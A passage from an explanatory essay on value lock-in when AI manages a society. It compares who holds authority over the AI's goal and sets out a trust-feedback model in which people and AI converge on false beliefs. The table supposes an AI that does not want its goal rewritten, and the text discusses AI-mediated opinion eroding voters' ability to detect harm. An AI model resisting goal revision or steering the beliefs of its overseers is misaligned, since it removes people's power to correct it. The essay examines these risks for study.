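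| Every rule open to revision, goal fixed | Nobody, or an AI that does not want to | Rewriting the AI | No |
| One unamendable clause | Voters, or judges who reinterpret it | A new constitution or a ruling | Yes |
| Dictator who could change course but never will | The dictator | An order | No, if "never" is accurate |
| Closed to everything except voting or reflection | Voters, or whoever does the reflecting | A vote or an agreed procedure | Yes, if they learn of the harm and are free to respond |

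Adaptation managed by AI counts as lock-in if no one can change its goal, however often the laws change, but not if voters can revise the goal and the AI will carry out their decision. Two societies could therefore have the same machines, granaries and daily policies, and differ only in whether anyone has authority over the goal.

Formal authority may mean little. MacAskill expects that a dictatorship after AGI could design its future citizens to approve of it, and their vote would then change nothing. A gentler version of the problem arises if people form their opinions by asking the AI, which has learned its own from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, models this loop. In its simulations, a group settled on a false belief once

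(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N is the number of agents, and the two λs measure how much people and AI trust each other. With 101 agents and trust of 0.05 in each direction, the product is 0.25 and beliefs move towards the truth. Raising trust to 0.2 in each direction makes the product 4, and the group becomes confident of something false. The model is far simpler than any electorate, but it shows how voters could keep full legal power over the goal but lose the ability to notice that the goal was harming them.

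The answers can also change over time. Finnveden and colleagues note that if an order becomes more stable gradually, there may be no single moment when its values become locked in. Voters should therefore occasionally test their authority by changing a minor part of the goal and checking that the AI obeys. If nobody has used that authority for 300 years, it may no longer work, and people might discover this only during a famine.
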